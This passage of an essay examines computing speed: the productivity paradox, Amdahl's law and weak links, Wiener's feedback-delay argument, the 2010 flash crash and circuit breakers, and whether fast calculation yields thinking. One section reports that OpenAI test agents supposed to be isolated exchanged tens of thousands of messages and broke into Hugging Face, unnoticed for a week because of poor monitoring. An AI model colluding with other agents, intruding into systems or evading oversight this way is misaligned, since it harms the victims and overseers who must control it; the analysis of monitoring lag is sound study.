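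David's account resembles Hamming's point that firms had to change their accounting before they gained much from mechanising it. It also did well as a forecast, since productivity revived about five years after the article appeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (2009) notes that people often credit the revival to investment and better technology.

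Delay can explain why computers brought no gain at first, but not why growth fell so far below its earlier rate after 1973. Firms may have lost some output while they learned to use the new machines, but they had spent too little on computers by the mid-1970s for this to explain much of the fall. Nor does delay explain why the revival stopped after 2004, when computers were still getting faster and firms were still reorganising. A further revival may be on its way, but if the delay can be any length, no slow decade would count against the theory.

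The delay was also much shorter in science, where Aldighieri and Malpassi found gains within years. A crystallographer could give the calculations to a machine without rebuilding the laboratory, but a firm that wanted to keep less stock in its warehouses also had to change how it dealt with suppliers.

### Are computers less important than plumbing?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, concluded in a 2000 article that computers and the internet were less important than electric light and motors, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor toilets. His main reason was diminishing returns. The first word processors saved typists from retyping whole pages. Later ones ran on computers that were many times faster, but typists could not type or think that much faster, so most of the extra speed went into less valuable improvements.

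Gordon also argued that much of the revival came from the industries that made computers, rather than from the far larger number that used them. The industries that made computers did improve fastest. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate from official data that total factor productivity grew by 12.8 percent a year in computers and electronics from 1987 to 2017, but by only 1.7 percent in retail and in car manufacturing. The timing fits Gordon's argument less well, because output per hour grew faster from 2000 to 2004 (3.5 percent a year) than in the boom from 1995 to 2000 (2.8 percent), even though spending on computers and telephone networks slumped after 2000. But the revival ended soon afterwards, as Gordon expected.

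The share of business income earned by information technology also seems to support him. Jones and Tonetti report that it was about 3.7 percent before the boom of the late 1990s and 4.3 percent at the boom's height, but only 3.0 percent in recent years.

But an input with a small share of income can still contribute a lot to growth. Economists estimate an input's contribution by multiplying its share of income by its growth rate. With a share of 3.5 percent and growth of 45 percent a year, computing would have added about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is most of the growth in labour productivity. The true figure is probably well below that, since information technology includes a lot besides processors, and most of it improved more slowly. Still, computers may have contributed much of the growth without making total growth any higher than before.

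Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes a similar point about a longer period. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet. Perhaps the country needed all these inventions just to keep growing at that rate.

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how much slower growth would have been if businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving. They find that at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. This is a rough estimate, and it covers all machines, not just computers. They had ChatGPT judge which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, and if the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, they can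 no longer calculate the loss. With other plausible assumptions about how easily one task can make up for another, the loss ranges from 57 percent to 134 percent, which is impossible. Still, the exercise shows why a steady growth rate is poor evidence that a technology had no effect.

### Benefits without a price

Perhaps computers did raise output and the statisticians missed it. They do count a better computer at the same price as more output, which is why the computer industry's figures look so good, but they have more trouble measuring what people do with computers. A free map on a phone may be better than a paper one, but when people stop buying paper maps, measured output falls.

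The official measure also deliberately excludes the output of governments, charities and households, which make up about a quarter of the economy. When a government weather service produces a better forecast, the measure rises only if the forecast helps some business, such as an airline, to produce more. It doesn't count the benefit to a family that cancels a picnic because of the forecast.

Missed benefits could explain the paradox, though, only if statisticians missed much more after 1973 than before, less between 1995 and 2004, and then more again. In 2017 Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago tested whether they could explain the slowdown after 2004. He calculated that the American economy would have been about $3 trillion a year larger if productivity growth had not slowed. Other economists' estimates of the benefits people get from the internet without paying came to far less.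 The slowdown had also affected dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used or made more information technology. So missed benefits probably explain little of the slowdown after 2004.

Free digital services such as maps could mean that all the growth figures are too low, but the same applies to older inventions. Gordon pointed out that the statistics also missed much of the value of electric light and clean running water, and a family that no longer had to carry water from a well might reasonably value that more than free maps.

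### If calculation is 5 percent of the job

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with five spent on calculation and the other 95 on deciding what to calculate, collecting the numbers, discussing the results and acting on them. A computer that calculates ten times as fast shortens the project to 95.5 hours, and one that calculates a million times as fast shortens it to 95 hours and a fraction of a second, because faster calculation can't save more than 5 percent of the total time.

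Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who designed computers for IBM. He made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. If p is the fraction of the job that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it becomes, then

speedup of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If calculation takes up 5 percent of a job, faster calculation can never speed up the whole job by a factor of more than 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. If it takes up 95 percent, the limit is 20. This is one reason the same machine could transform the work of the Army's ballistics staff and do little for a law firm.

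Amdahl's law assumes that people use a faster computer to solve the same problem. In 1988 John Gustafson, who worked on highly parallel computers at Sandia National Laboratories, objected that people usually give a faster machine a bigger problem, as weather forecasters did when they moved to finer grids. This is a good objection when more calculation makes the result more valuable, but not for work like payroll, where calculating wages to more decimal places wouldn't make the employees any better off.

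We can turn the same idea into a simple model of an economy. Let x be the speed of calculation and z the speed of everything else. If each unit of output needs equal amounts of both at the start, total output is

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ x + 0.5 ÷ z)

This is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, except that z can change too. In the table, z stays at 1. The last column gives the share of time spent on calculation, which in a competitive market would also be calculation's share of income.

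| Speed of calculation (x) | Output (Y) | Calculation's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.999998 | 0.0001% |

A millionfold gain in speed doesn't quite double output. The first factor of ten brings more than four fifths of the increase, and the last four together raise output by 1 percent. Doubling z would have raised output by only a third at the start, but it doubles output once x has reached a million.

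### Weak links

Economists call inputs like these weak links, because output depends mostly on whichever input is scarcest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this idea to a model of a whole economy that automates one task after another. It draws on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy. When farming became more productive, for example, food became cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so more of their money went to things that had not become cheaper, such as haircuts and schooling. Growth then depends increasingly on what is, in the paper's words, "essential and yet hard to improve".

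Their model also suggests how enormous changes could produce steady growth. Suppose that machines do the automated tasks so cheaply that these no longer limit output, and that the remaining tasks combine in the same way as x and z above. If businesses automate half of the remaining tasks, they can put twice as many people on each of the others, and only half as many tasks still limit output. Output therefore rises fourfold. Similarly, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year raises output by about 2 percent a year. Whole occupations could disappear over a century with little change in the growth rate.

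Charles Jones, who worked on both this paper and the one with Tonetti, applies the idea to computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He observes that a person with a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a step in solving many equations at once) almost instantly, but somebody has to decide which matrix to invert.

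How strong this effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace one input with another when prices change. It is zero if they have to use inputs in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. In the example with x and z it is one half. Jones and Tonetti show that if an input with a share s of income becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

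(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. With s and σ both equal to one half, this gives the factor of 2 that the table approaches. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. With an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 2 percent.

Estimates of the elasticity vary, and most concern capital and labour in general, not computers. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Unlimited software adds less than 1 percent to output at 0.3 and about 14 percent at 0.87, which is still a modest gain. At an elasticity of 1, the formula gives infinite output, so the result is sensitive to a number that economists don't know well.

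Weak links and Gordon's diminishing returns both predict the fall in computing's share of income since 2000 quite well, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from this evidence. If Gordon is right, people have already found the best uses of computers, and more speed will be worth little whatever else improves, but if weak links are the cause, more speed will become valuable again once people remove whatever is holding the work up. David's factory owners did something like this when they moved their machines. People often remove a bottleneck by reorganising a firm, so the explanations based on delay and bottlenecks are more compatible than the debate sometimes suggests.

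Neither explains the fall in growth after 1973. Something other than computers probably caused most of it.

### Trains, timetables and the control revolution

All the explanations so far for the computer's disappointing results rest on the assumption that it began something new. The sociologist James Beniger argued in *The Control Revolution* (1986) that the computer was part of a change already a century old.

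Before steam power, goods moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship, and a merchant could keep track of them with letters and a ledger. Then factories and railways made goods move faster, while the methods for keeping track of them stayed the same. Beniger called the result a crisis of control. In 1841 two trains of the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on and killed two people. The company responded by dividing the line into sections, with managers who had fixed duties and reported regularly to their superiors. It was one of the first American businesses run this way.

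Similar problems appeared in factories, which had to coordinate many stages of production, and then in selling, because manufacturers now made more oatmeal and cigarettes than people were used to buying. Businesses responded with the telegraph, standard time, filing systems, national advertising and punched-card machines. By Beniger's count, the share of American workers whose main job was to handle information rose from less than a tenth in 1880 to about a quarter in 1930, well before electronic computers existed. He saw the computer as the latest of these responses.

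This is a strong case for continuity. The almanac offices and the Army's ballistics laboratory fit it, as does IBM, which sold punched-card machines to businesses for decades before it sold them computers. It could also explain why growth did not jump. If each increase in production creates more to keep track of, some of the extra calculation goes into keeping delays and confusion from getting worse.

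But an old problem can have a new solution. People needed to send messages long before the telegraph, yet it still changed how they traded. Beniger's history also depends on speed, since trains created a new kind of organisation by moving too fast for the old methods. His argument therefore makes the computer less exceptional, but speed still matters.

### What growth rates can miss

Beniger's managers suggest another reply to Solow, which is that how people organise their work can change a great deal while output per hour rises at its usual pace. In the early 1960s American Airlines and IBM built SABRE, which kept the airline's reservations on a central computer. Before that, sales offices in different cities could not all know at once how many seats were left on a flight, so the airline had to hold some back to avoid selling the same seat twice. With SABRE, any office could sell the last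 seat. In the productivity figures, this appears as a few more passengers per flight and fewer clerks. SABRE also changed what a traveller could arrange in a single telephone call, which nobody has a good way to include in output per hour.

Anyone who replies that the statistics miss the change has to be able to say what changed, as we can with SABRE. Otherwise the same reply would excuse any technology that failed to bring the expected benefits.

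Computers may have changed the economy a lot even if its growth rate stayed steady. Economic historians think output per person in Britain grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1760 and 1830, at the height of the Industrial Revolution, yet few of them conclude that little happened. Electricity also left the long-run American growth rate about the same. But steady growth gives some reason to doubt that computers changed the economy more than steam or electricity did.

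## What happens when machines act faster than people can respond?

SABRE's speed gave people more control, because an airline's offices learned of each sale in time to act on it. But in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that people may be too slow to control their machines at all. A car, for example, may hit a wall before its driver can notice the danger and stop.

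### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people.
2. People control a machine by feedback, which means that they observe what it is doing and then correct it.
3. Understanding what a machine is doing can take longer than the machine needs to finish the job.
4. So people may have the power to stop a machine and still not know in time that they should.

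Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the brain no longer receives signals about their position. The patient is strong enough to stand but falls over. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it.

One of Wiener's examples involves a machine that isn't particularly fast. The owner of a bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible, and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier. The outcome depends on how quickly the bottles pile up compared with how quickly the owner hears about it. He concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

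Wiener also discussed an IBM program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of training. Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that the press of the time presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines would take over.

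Samuel's reply reasonably answers Butler, but it doesn't address Wiener's point about speed, because a machine can do harm without a will, as a car does when it crashes. In drafts of a review, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings, even though he estimated that computers were a million times faster than the brain. The previous twenty years supported his view, since computers had become much faster and most had stayed under control.

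### How much delay is too much?

Wiener didn't say how slow a person can be before control fails, but a simple model gives an answer. Let x be how far a system has strayed from where we want it, and suppose that it strays faster the further it has gone, as when falling prices frighten more people into selling. A controller pushes back in proportion to the x it measured a time T ago, which is the feedback delay. Then

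rate of change of x = a × (x now) − k × (x a time T ago)

where a is the rate at which the disturbance grows by itself and k is the strength of the push. If k is less than a, the disturbance keeps growing. But if k is too large, the controller is still pushing when x has already returned to zero, and it overcorrects like the driver who sees the road a second late.

The controller's strength, k, has to lie between these limits, which move closer together as the delay grows. When a × T is 0.1, any k between 1 and 15 times a will steady the system. At 0.5 the upper limit is about 2.5 times a, and at 0.9 it is only 1.17 times a. When a × T reaches 1, the limits meet and no strength works. The controller can therefore steady the system only if the delay is shorter than about 1.44 times the time the disturbance takes to double.

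A realistic T for a person is about one second. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, give this as the least time someone needs in many activities to notice a signal and physically react. They also mention a chip that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Signals also take time to travel, so the table uses a total of a hundredth of a second for the computer. It shows a × T for three disturbances.

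| Disturbance doubles every | Person (T = 1 second) | Computer (T = 0.01 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| 0.005 seconds | 139 | 1.4 |

The person can handle only the slowest of these disturbances, the computer can handle two, and neither can handle the fastest. A controller that also accounts for how quickly x is changing can cope with a longer delay, and one that predicts well can cope with a longer one still. But predicting well requires knowing how the system behaves, and people often don't know that when something has gone wrong.

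Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic feedback shift" for what happens when a controller becomes fast enough to steady a system that used to sway back and forth. Control can disappear just as suddenly when the system speeds up and the controller doesn't. One of his examples is empires, where the capital can't hold a rebellious province if its troops arrive only after the province has had time to raise an army. Emperors therefore let local governors act without asking.

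Letting a computer make fast decisions is much like appointing a governor. In both cases, the person who delegated the decisions may find out late what was done. Sandberg adds that people can lose control even when every part works properly, because the parts interact badly or can't coordinate in time. He counts an intelligence explosion as the extreme case.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of two federal regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the crash to one investor's decision to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index.

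The investor used a program to do the selling. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the buyers of the contracts and soon began selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3 percent.

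The worst came a minute later, when high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth like a hot potato, according to the regulators' official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

The hot potato trading was dangerous because the selling program responded to volume. Total trading in those seconds came to about 55,000 contracts. If trading had continued at that pace for a full minute, the 9 percent rule would have required the program to sell about 21,000 contracts in the next minute. It would have sold as if buyers were eager, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

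People had enough time to notice the crash and press a button, since prices took three minutes to fall 3 percent, but they were too slow to understand it. Many traders sensibly stop buying when they don't know why prices are falling. The T in the model therefore includes the time needed to work out what is happening, which can be much longer than a person's reaction time. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. This delay illustrates Wiener's point that people may not understand what a machine has done until long after it has finished.

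### Price swings that last less than a second

Other price swings are over before anyone could react. Johnson and colleagues searched price records from 2006 to 2011, accurate to the millisecond, for many shares on several exchanges. They counted an event whenever a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or more than ten per trading day across the market. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

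They also found that the short events differ from the longer ones. The sizes of events that lasted more than a second fit a power law, in which events become rarer by the same factor each time their size doubles. The sizes stopped fitting this pattern once they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that below these durations people no longer take part and only machines move prices.

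Their explanation is that very fast programs have to be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from and many end up using the same one. In their model, N traders look at the last m price movements, which allows 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, the traders' choices mostly cancel out and price swings grow with √N. If there are fewer, many traders make the same choice and the swings grow with N itself. With 1,000 traders, the typical imbalance between buyers and sellers is around 30 when strategies are plentiful. When m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and their formulas put the imbalance between about 144 and 204.

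In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues claimed that greater speed had produced "a new behavioural regime" in markets rather than just speeding up what they already did. If this is correct, it is one of the clearest differences in kind that anyone has measured.

The number of events makes the evidence for trading without people look stronger than it is. The search stopped at 1.5 seconds, so the events in which people might have taken part all lasted between 1 and 1.5 seconds, and there were relatively few of them. A small sample fits a power law more easily than a large one. The data also didn't identify the traders, so Johnson and colleagues had to infer the absence of people from how long the events lasted.

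Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied similar events in the four most volatile months of 2006 to 2011 and attributed them to the market's rules. American shares trade on many exchanges at once, and the rules protect only the best price quoted on each. With an "intermarket sweep order", a trader can take those best prices and then keep trading at much worse ones on a single exchange, even though the next-best prices on other exchanges are better. The price on that exchange plunges without many programs reacting to one another.

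*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) supports a third explanation, that too few people were offering to trade. It applied much the same definition to 100 heavily traded shares in each of two years, and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase came partly from a single day, 28 January 2021, when investors who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back. There were 492 events that day, 444 of them in American Airlines.

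Larger price jumps tended to come with less trading. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was already widening before an event began, and most events happened just after the main session opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when offers are scarce. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders cancel their offers, leaving gaps between the remaining ones, and that an ordinary order then moves the price across a gap. An earlier study of 2007 and 2008 found that single large orders triggered 60 percent of the events. People can cancel offers and place large orders just as programs can.

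This seems the best-supported explanation, though Henrichs and colleagues don't rule out others. It also fits what usually happened afterwards. Both of the 25-millisecond examples recovered quickly, but in the larger samples the price usually stayed near its new level for at least the next 50 trades. If the machines had overreacted together, the price would more plausibly have recovered.

Speed may not have caused most of these events, but it still left people no time to respond. Someone who places a large order by hand can set off a crash that ends before they can react.

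Trading firms also have little reason to slow down. Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable built to save traders 5 milliseconds, and Sandberg cites claims that an advantage of one millisecond is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Traders competing over milliseconds can't stop to check facts. In 2013, for example, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place forty years earlier.

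### Circuit breakers

The crash of 2010 ended after a computer stopped the trading. The E-mini trades on a Chicago exchange that had a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when some measure passes a limit. According to IFM (2011), the gap between offers to buy and sell had widened enough to set it off. The circuit breaker was meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level.

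CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the five-second pause started the recovery by giving traders time to enter new orders. CME Group had an obvious interest in praising its own system, but the slides that SEC (2010) presented that May also date the rebound from the pause. In the model, a circuit breaker sets the growth rate to zero for long enough to let people catch up.

Five seconds is long enough to notice a low price and place an order, but not to find out why the price is low. DWW, a law firm, noted that a five-minute pause should give buyers a better chance to catch up. It added that some people doubted even this would be enough, given how sophisticated the programs are and how closely the world's markets are connected. The five-second pause in Chicago didn't stop trading in individual shares, a few of which sold for a penny in the minutes that followed.

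In June 2010 American exchanges began to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. That rule would miss nearly all the events that Johnson and colleagues counted. A much tighter limit would halt trading many times a day, often for price changes that reflected real news, and would still come too late to prevent a fall that takes 25 milliseconds.

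According to Sandberg, the designer of any circuit breaker has to choose something for it to measure. The breaker will give false alarms if the measure sometimes passes the limit when nothing is wrong, and it will miss any problem that doesn't affect the measure. He thinks this can create a false sense of security, because people prepare for the kind of crash they have already seen.

Traders can also respond to the circuit breaker itself. China introduced a market-wide breaker for stocks at the start of January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after it had ended trading early on two days. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before the next halt could stop them.

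### Governors and telegrams

People left fast corrections to machines long before there were computers. In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor, two heavy balls that spun with the engine. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve. No attendant could have adjusted the valve so often or so promptly. Governors could also overcorrect, making the engine speed up and slow down repeatedly, and in 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of when this happens.

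A steam engine's governor controls one quantity, and its builder can work out in advance how it will move the valve. An attendant who sees the engine malfunction can shut off the steam. But in 2010 thousands of trading programs that different firms had written, mostly in secret, were responding to one another's trades, and nobody could have worked out in advance how they would behave together.

The telegraph is a better precedent for events that move faster than people can judge them. Stephen Kern argued in his 1983 book *The Culture of Time and Space* that the telegraph helped cause the First World War. In late July 1914, telegrams and telephone calls reached Europe's leaders faster than they could think about them. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia only 48 hours to accept its demands, and Germany later gave Russia only 12 hours to stop preparing for war.

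The telegraph made these deadlines possible, but political leaders chose them. Austria-Hungary took nearly four weeks after the assassination of its archduke to send its demands, and its leaders kept the deadline short because they didn't want a negotiation. Slow messages could also be deadly. In January 1815, British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe. A telegraph could have prevented the deaths in that battle. Faster messages speed up quarrels, but they also let people correct mistakes sooner, so their overall effect isn't obvious.

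Even in 1914 people had hours to decide. Sandberg notes that a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington, just enough for a telephone call, but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi. Those deadlines are due to rockets, not computers. Computers have added many events that begin and end within a single human reaction time, in a market that is supposed to reflect people's decisions. I don't know of an earlier case on anything like that scale.

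### The intrusion of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

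METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and published its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The intrusion lasted for days, so people had time to react, as they would not in a 25-millisecond price swing. Speed presumably let the agents do more in that time than human intruders would have, but it can't explain why another week passed before OpenAI identified them.

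The scale was a more serious obstacle. At ten seconds per item, one person would need about 194 hours to look through everything the agents exchanged, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. But a hundred people could have done it in two hours, and a program could have picked out suspicious messages much sooner.

Poor monitoring therefore seems to explain most of the lag. People had little reason to look for a conversation among agents they believed were isolated, so they couldn't divide up the work of reading it. OpenAI was in much the same position as Wiener's patient with ataxia, since it could stop the agents but didn't know it needed to. Responding to alarms faster would not have helped much, because there was no alarm.

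## Does fast calculation lead to fast thinking?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could write programs, make plans and send each other messages about them. The trading programs of 2010 could do none of this. Computers became much faster in between, so speed is one possible explanation for the difference. By the early 1960s, at least one mathematician expected fast electronics to produce machines that think.

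### Faster than a neuron, slower than a brain

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, made his estimate in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He put the number of neurons in the brain's cortex at about ten billion. Each has perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which it receives signals, for a total of a trillion. A machine with that many parts would be very expensive. But Good expected electronic parts to become about a million times as fast as a neuron, so he thought he might have overestimated the cost. Presumably he meant that one fast part could do the work of many slow ones by taking each in turn, in which case a million parts could replace the trillion dendrites.

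I. J. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, building one with the potential of a human baby would mostly take money. People could bring it up, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

That year the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose formula for computing power Nordhaus later used, reached what looks like the opposite result. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) estimated that a typical computer was a million times less powerful than a brain. He measured power as the information needed to specify a device's next action, multiplied by how often it acts. The computer was a PDP-10, which was common in AI laboratories. Each of its instructions picked one of 2⁵ commands, one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations,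 which is 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits. At a million instructions a second, that makes 27 million bits a second, which Moravec lowered to about 10 million because different sequences of instructions can have the same result.

| | Brain | PDP-10 | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one part | 1,000 changes a second | 1 million steps a second | computer, by 1,000 |
| Information per change | 1 bit | about 10 bits | computer, by 10 |
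| Parts working at once | 40 billion | 1 | brain, by 40 billion |
| Total | 4 × 10¹³ bits a second | 10⁷ bits a second | brain, by 4 million |

The two factors of a million don't conflict, because Good compared the speed of single parts and Moravec compared total throughput. In Moravec's figures, the computer took steps a thousand times as fast as a neuron, but its total throughput was lower because it took them one at a time. Good was also right about the parts, since LineShine's clock ticks 1.55 billion times a second, about 1.5 million times as often as Moravec's neuron can change.

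A machine that generated random numbers quickly would score very well on Moravec's measure, which is an obvious weakness. But he also made an estimate from human vision that avoids this problem. In a longer essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that the visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He lowered this figure to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to the whole picture.

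### What happened in 1978 and 2010

Good's date was much too early. In August 1978 the chess master David Levy won a ten-year bet that no computer would beat him in a match, although a program from Northwestern University won one game and drew another. According to Moravec, other programs could recognise spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words, or decide whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft. Good had allowed for being wrong, and wrote that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were extremely useful for finding information but not very intelligent.

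Moravec made one forecast about hardware and another about intelligence. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 10,000 in twenty years, so that a computer as powerful as a brain would cost ten million dollars by the twenty-first century. He equated that power with a million PDP-10s, or a trillion instructions a second. ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, reached a trillion arithmetic operations a second in December 1996. It cost several times the price he forecast, but by 2008 a graphics card with the same peak speed cost a few hundred dollars.

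He also expected "truly smart machines by 2010". He based the date on a comparison with evolution, which had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and about as long again to reach humans. Engineers had taken about thirty years for each comparable step, reaching electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and partly intelligent programs by 1980. The next step was due in 2010, but it didn't happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that in 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker was still joking that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been.

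Moravec may have underestimated the brain's speed. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sejnowski doubted that existing electronic technology could ever match that speed, but Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, reached it in 2008. So by 2010 the largest computers met even the higher estimate, and none was nearly as intelligent as a person. This is good evidence that fast arithmetic isn't enough for thought.

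The AI researcher Yorick Wilks went further, arguing in a lecture that it is hard to connect speed with any advance in a program's intelligence, because engineers can always get more raw speed by adding parallel hardware (Wilks, 2019). But chess was already an exception. Moravec credited much of the Northwestern program's success to its computer, which was about ten times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs. A chess program that can examine more moves in the time allowed usually plays better. Speed improves a program's ability when somebody has already found a procedure that gives better results with more steps. In 1978, nobody had such a procedure for most of what people do with their minds.

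### The computer that learned nothing

In 1972, Lord Bowden objected to the idea that computers were on their way to thinking. The Atlas computer at the University of Manchester was among the fastest in the world when it began work in 1962. Bowden remarked that after nearly a decade of use, it was no more intelligent than on the day its builders switched it on.

This was a fair description of Atlas, which followed its programmers' instructions and retained nothing from running them. It was less fair to computers in general, because Samuel's checkers program had already improved with practice. The program judged a position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side, and adjusted the weights according to how the games went.

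Modern language models learn in a broadly similar way, but with billions of weights or more. The program predicts the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next piece of text. All of this is arithmetic, so a faster computer can train a model on more text in a day, or train one with more weights.

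Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A PDP-10 running at a million steps a second would have needed ten billion years. LineShine could do that many operations in about 40 hours at its HPL speed. Speed has a threshold effect for this kind of learning, much like the one in weather forecasting, because no laboratory would start a training run that it couldn't finish.

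The return on extra computation is steady but small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error fell roughly as the 0.05 power of the computation used to train it:

error ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the error by about 11 percent, and a million times as much only halves it. But a small fall in error can come with a large gain in what people can do with a model, because the model may have to learn grammar, facts and some arithmetic to predict text slightly better.

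Games show the effect of speed more directly. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, starting from only the rules, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours and then beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. A person who played one game an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 22,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero could practise this fast because chess can be played entirely inside a computer. A robot learning to fold shirts can practise only as fast as it can handle real cloth, unless its designers can simulate cloth well enough.

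Good had suggested something like this in 1962. He thought a machine might need networks of partly random connections, trained with reward and correction like a baby. Moravec complained that AI researchers were looking for clever shortcuts because their machines were too slow to try the obvious methods. He compared the problem to flight, where a good enough engine can get even a roof shingle into the air and designers can refine the wings later. Both men look more perceptive now than they did in 2010. But researchers also needed better training methods and a vast supply of text, and neither came from faster chips alone.

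Bowden's remark still applies to most language models in one respect. Their weights don't change while people use them, so a year of answering questions adds no knowledge to a model unless its developers train it again.

### Does a mind have to be fast?

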